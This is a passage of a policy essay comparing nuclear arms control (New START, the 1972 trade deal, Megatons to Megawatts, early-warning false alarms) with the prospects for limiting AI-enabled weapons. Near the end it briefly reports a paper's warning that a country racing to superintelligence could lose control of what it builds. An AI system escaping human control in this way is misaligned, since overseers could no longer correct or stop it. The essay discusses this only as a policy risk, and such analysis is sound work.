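New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023. He argued, according to the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, that Russia could not accept American inspections while the United States sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia said it would still keep to the treaty's limits.

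Putin later offered to keep the limits informally after the treaty expired. The United States let it expire without replying (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). There was reportedly a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). In August, when those six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue between the two countries (Kommersant, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

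The Shenzhen declaration of 19 November promised talks on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Trump told Fox News that morning that China had asked the United States to cut 2,000 warheads in return for a halt to China's own build-up. That would leave the United States with about 1,700, and he called it "a hard thing" for him to do. In his published remarks, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate. This may be an opening or just an omission. An analyst quoted in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026) thought that China had avoided committing to three-way negotiations.

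Arsenals are growing again. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in 2025, though part of that increase comes from their reassessment of Russia's stockpile. It was the ninth annual rise in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The total including retired warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones.

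China has more launchers for land-based long-range missiles than either the United States or Russia. It added about 20 warheads in 2025. *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026) cites a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035. To reach that number, China would have to add nearly 100 a year, about five times as many as it added in 2025.

The nuclear treaties survived several bad periods in relations between Washington and Moscow, but they ended while Russia was at war in Ukraine and Washington wanted China included. Negotiators of a treaty on AI-enabled weapons would face both problems from the start.

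### The 1972 trade agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union once tried to combine trade with arms control. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed SALT I and the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. That October their governments signed a trade agreement. Washington would charge the same low tariffs on Soviet goods as on most other countries' goods, and Moscow would repay part of its debt from the Second World War. The Soviet Union also gained access to American government credit. Kissinger hoped that a growing number of such ties would give Moscow a reason to behave with restraint.

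Congress had to approve the low tariffs. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik won an amendment denying them to communist countries that restricted emigration. Their main concern was Soviet Jews, whom Moscow charged heavily for leaving or refused to let go. Congress also limited new government credit to $300 million over four years. President Ford signed the law on 3 January 1975, and within two weeks Moscow had repudiated the trade agreement. The number of Jews allowed to leave fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975.

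The case that trade caused the restraint is weak. The arms talks had begun in 1969, and the leaders signed SALT I five months before the trade agreement. Moscow also had other reasons to sign, as it had caught up in missiles and wanted to limit American missile defences. The prospect of trade may have made Brezhnev keener on a deal, since Nixon had held trade back until relations improved. But the Soviet Union kept to SALT I after the trade agreement collapsed, and it signed SALT II in 1979. Its stockpile grew quickly throughout, whether or not the trade agreement was in place.

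Kissinger later argued that Congress had taken away the trade rewards before they could work. He may be right, because the two countries never traded enough to test the idea. American exports to the Soviet Union were about $1.2 billion in 1973, less than 2 per cent of the American total, and much of that was grain, which the Soviets could also buy elsewhere.

Moscow lost the low tariffs over its emigration policy even though it was keeping to its arms agreements, which gives a rival good reason to doubt an American offer of trade. If Washington offered China lower tariffs in return for limits on drones, Congress could withdraw them over Taiwan or human rights. A promise that Congress had already approved would be worth more but much harder to obtain.

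### Megatons to Megawatts

The second attempt went much better. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium, poorly guarded stores and very little money. Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, proposed in 1991 that the United States buy the uranium as fuel for power stations. In 1993 the two governments agreed on the sale of 500 tonnes, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and the last shipment arrived in 2013.

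Weapons uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, while most power stations use fuel with less than 5 per cent, so Russian plants diluted it. Mixing one kilogram of weapons uranium with 28 kilograms of uranium containing 1.5 per cent uranium-235 gives 29 kilograms containing about 4.5 per cent. The 500 tonnes became some 14,500 tonnes of reactor fuel, which for many years supplied about a tenth of America's electricity. American monitors could visit the Russian plants to check that the material came from weapons. Russia earned about $17 billion, or roughly $850,000 for each warhead's worth of uranium.

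The sales gave Russia a reason to turn the uranium from its retired warheads into something it couldn't quickly use in a bomb again, and they kept the material away from thieves and smugglers. Russia was already retiring the warheads because the Cold War had ended, so the sales did not cause it to disarm, but without them it might have kept the uranium. The programme survived the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and Russia's 2008 war with Georgia, probably because each side kept getting something it wanted with every shipment.

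The uranium deal worked because Russia had stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons and had far more than it needed. A similar purchase would not work for AI-enabled weapons. If the United States bought up Chinese drones, it would be paying the factories to make more. Buying targeting software would not help either, because the seller could keep a copy. Jervis's recommendation to make small exchanges, with a check after each one before the next, might still apply. If China ever traded magnets for limits on large American drones, it could deliver the magnets this way.

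### How AI-enabled weapons differ

| | Nuclear weapons | AI-enabled weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which take large plants to make | Mostly ordinary parts; powerful chips matter mainly for large models |
| Countable units | Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers | Small drones fit in a truck; armies can copy software freely |
| Detectable tests | Instruments around the world pick up all but very small explosions | A test can look like an ordinary flight or take place inside a computer |
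| Civilian overlap | Narrow: power stations, research and medicine | Very wide |
| Cost | Enormous | Low for small drones, high for combat jets |
| Spread | Nine states in 81 years | Dozens of states and some armed groups |
| Mutual destruction | Likely in a large nuclear war | Not from these weapons alone |

Almost every difference in the table makes a ban harder for AI-enabled weapons than for nuclear ones. The scarcity of materials matters most, because a country that can't get plutonium or enriched uranium can't build a bomb, however good its physicists are. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI, but small drones don't need them.

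Inspecting software would also expose more secrets than inspecting nuclear sites. In their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe note that states accepted nuclear inspectors partly because a visit to a power station reveals very little about a country's army.

Vaynman and Volpe don't think this makes agreement impossible. Long-range missiles and the rockets that launch satellites were at first much the same machine. By the 1970s the superpowers kept their missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets stood on open pads, so an outsider could easily tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI similarly distinct, for instance by running it on separate hardware or giving it a mark that inspectors could check. But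 the superpowers built silos to protect their missiles, and the clear distinction was a side effect. A military has no such reason to mark its drones, and it has a strong incentive to let them pass for civilian ones.

Nuclear weapons and missile defences were so expensive that both superpowers could save a good deal by limiting them. Limiting cheap drones would save much less, so governments have one less reason to negotiate.

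Nuclear weapons also deter in a way that AI-enabled weapons don't. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and leaders have good reason to fear being the next to use one. A nuclear treaty could build on that reluctance, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would have to restrain armies that already fight every day with drones very like them. India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, attacked each other with drones in May 2025 and stopped after four days. Nuclear deterrence may have helped to keep that conflict short, but it didn't prevent the drone attacks.

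James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even artificial general intelligence would not let a country safely destroy a rival's nuclear forces. If he is right, nuclear weapons will continue to limit how far a drone war between great powers can spread.

### Maas's lessons and the false alarms

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas drew three lessons for military AI from nuclear history in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). The most hopeful is that shared rules can slow the spread of a weapon. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them now, and South Africa dismantled the bombs it had built. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped, but so did the shortage of bomb material and American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany.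 Autonomous weapons don't depend on a scarce material, so rules on them would lack that help.

Maas also argues that a small, organised group of experts can change what governments want. American scientists concluded in the 1960s that missile defences would speed up the race, because each side would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. They argued this to their own government and to Soviet scientists. In 1967 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it angrily because he saw nothing wrong with defending one's own country. Five years later the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty. AI researchers have signed open letters in much larger numbers, but they agree less on what governments should do, and many work for companies that sell to armies.

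The third lesson, about accidents, uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", which Maas applies to systems whose designers can't rule out accidents because many parts affect each other quickly and in unexpected ways. Nuclear warning systems have had several. In November 1979, a training program made American screens show a large Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight as the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide and reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles.

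Petrov's judgement is a reason to keep a person in charge, as Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 to do for nuclear weapons. But Maas doubts that a human in the loop is enough. Petrov had grounds for doubting the warning system, while an operator who sees only what the software has selected may have no grounds for doubting it.

The absence of nuclear war also does not show that such systems are safe, because it is compatible with a risk that few people would knowingly accept. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of getting through 77 years without one would still be about 46 per cent.

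### When the prize is superintelligence

Some of the most alarming comparisons with the nuclear race are about AI in general rather than weapons. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and two colleagues warn that a country racing to build superintelligence could lose the race, cause a war or lose control of what it builds. They see the first two dangers as familiar from earlier races. The third has no counterpart in nuclear history, because a bomb has no goals of its own. It hardly applies to a drone that hunts tanks either, though such a drone can attack the wrong target.

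They also doubt that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence in the way the superpowers raced to build nuclear bombs, because they don't yet see the same secrecy or controls on technology. We can infer little from this about autonomous weapons, because armies develop them much more secretly than companies develop chatbots.

Proposals to put advanced AI research under an international monopoly have been compared with the Baruch Plan of 1946. Under that plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled every dangerous nuclear activity. The United States, which then had the only bombs, would have given them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and did not want foreign inspectors on its territory. The plan would have required it to stop its own programme while the Americans still had their weapons and the knowledge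 to make more.

A ban on autonomous weapons would raise the same question of who goes first, which would be harder to settle. In 1946 the United States had a small number of bombs it could have handed over. An army that gave up its autonomous drones today would still have the software, factories and remote-controlled drones to rebuild the force in weeks.
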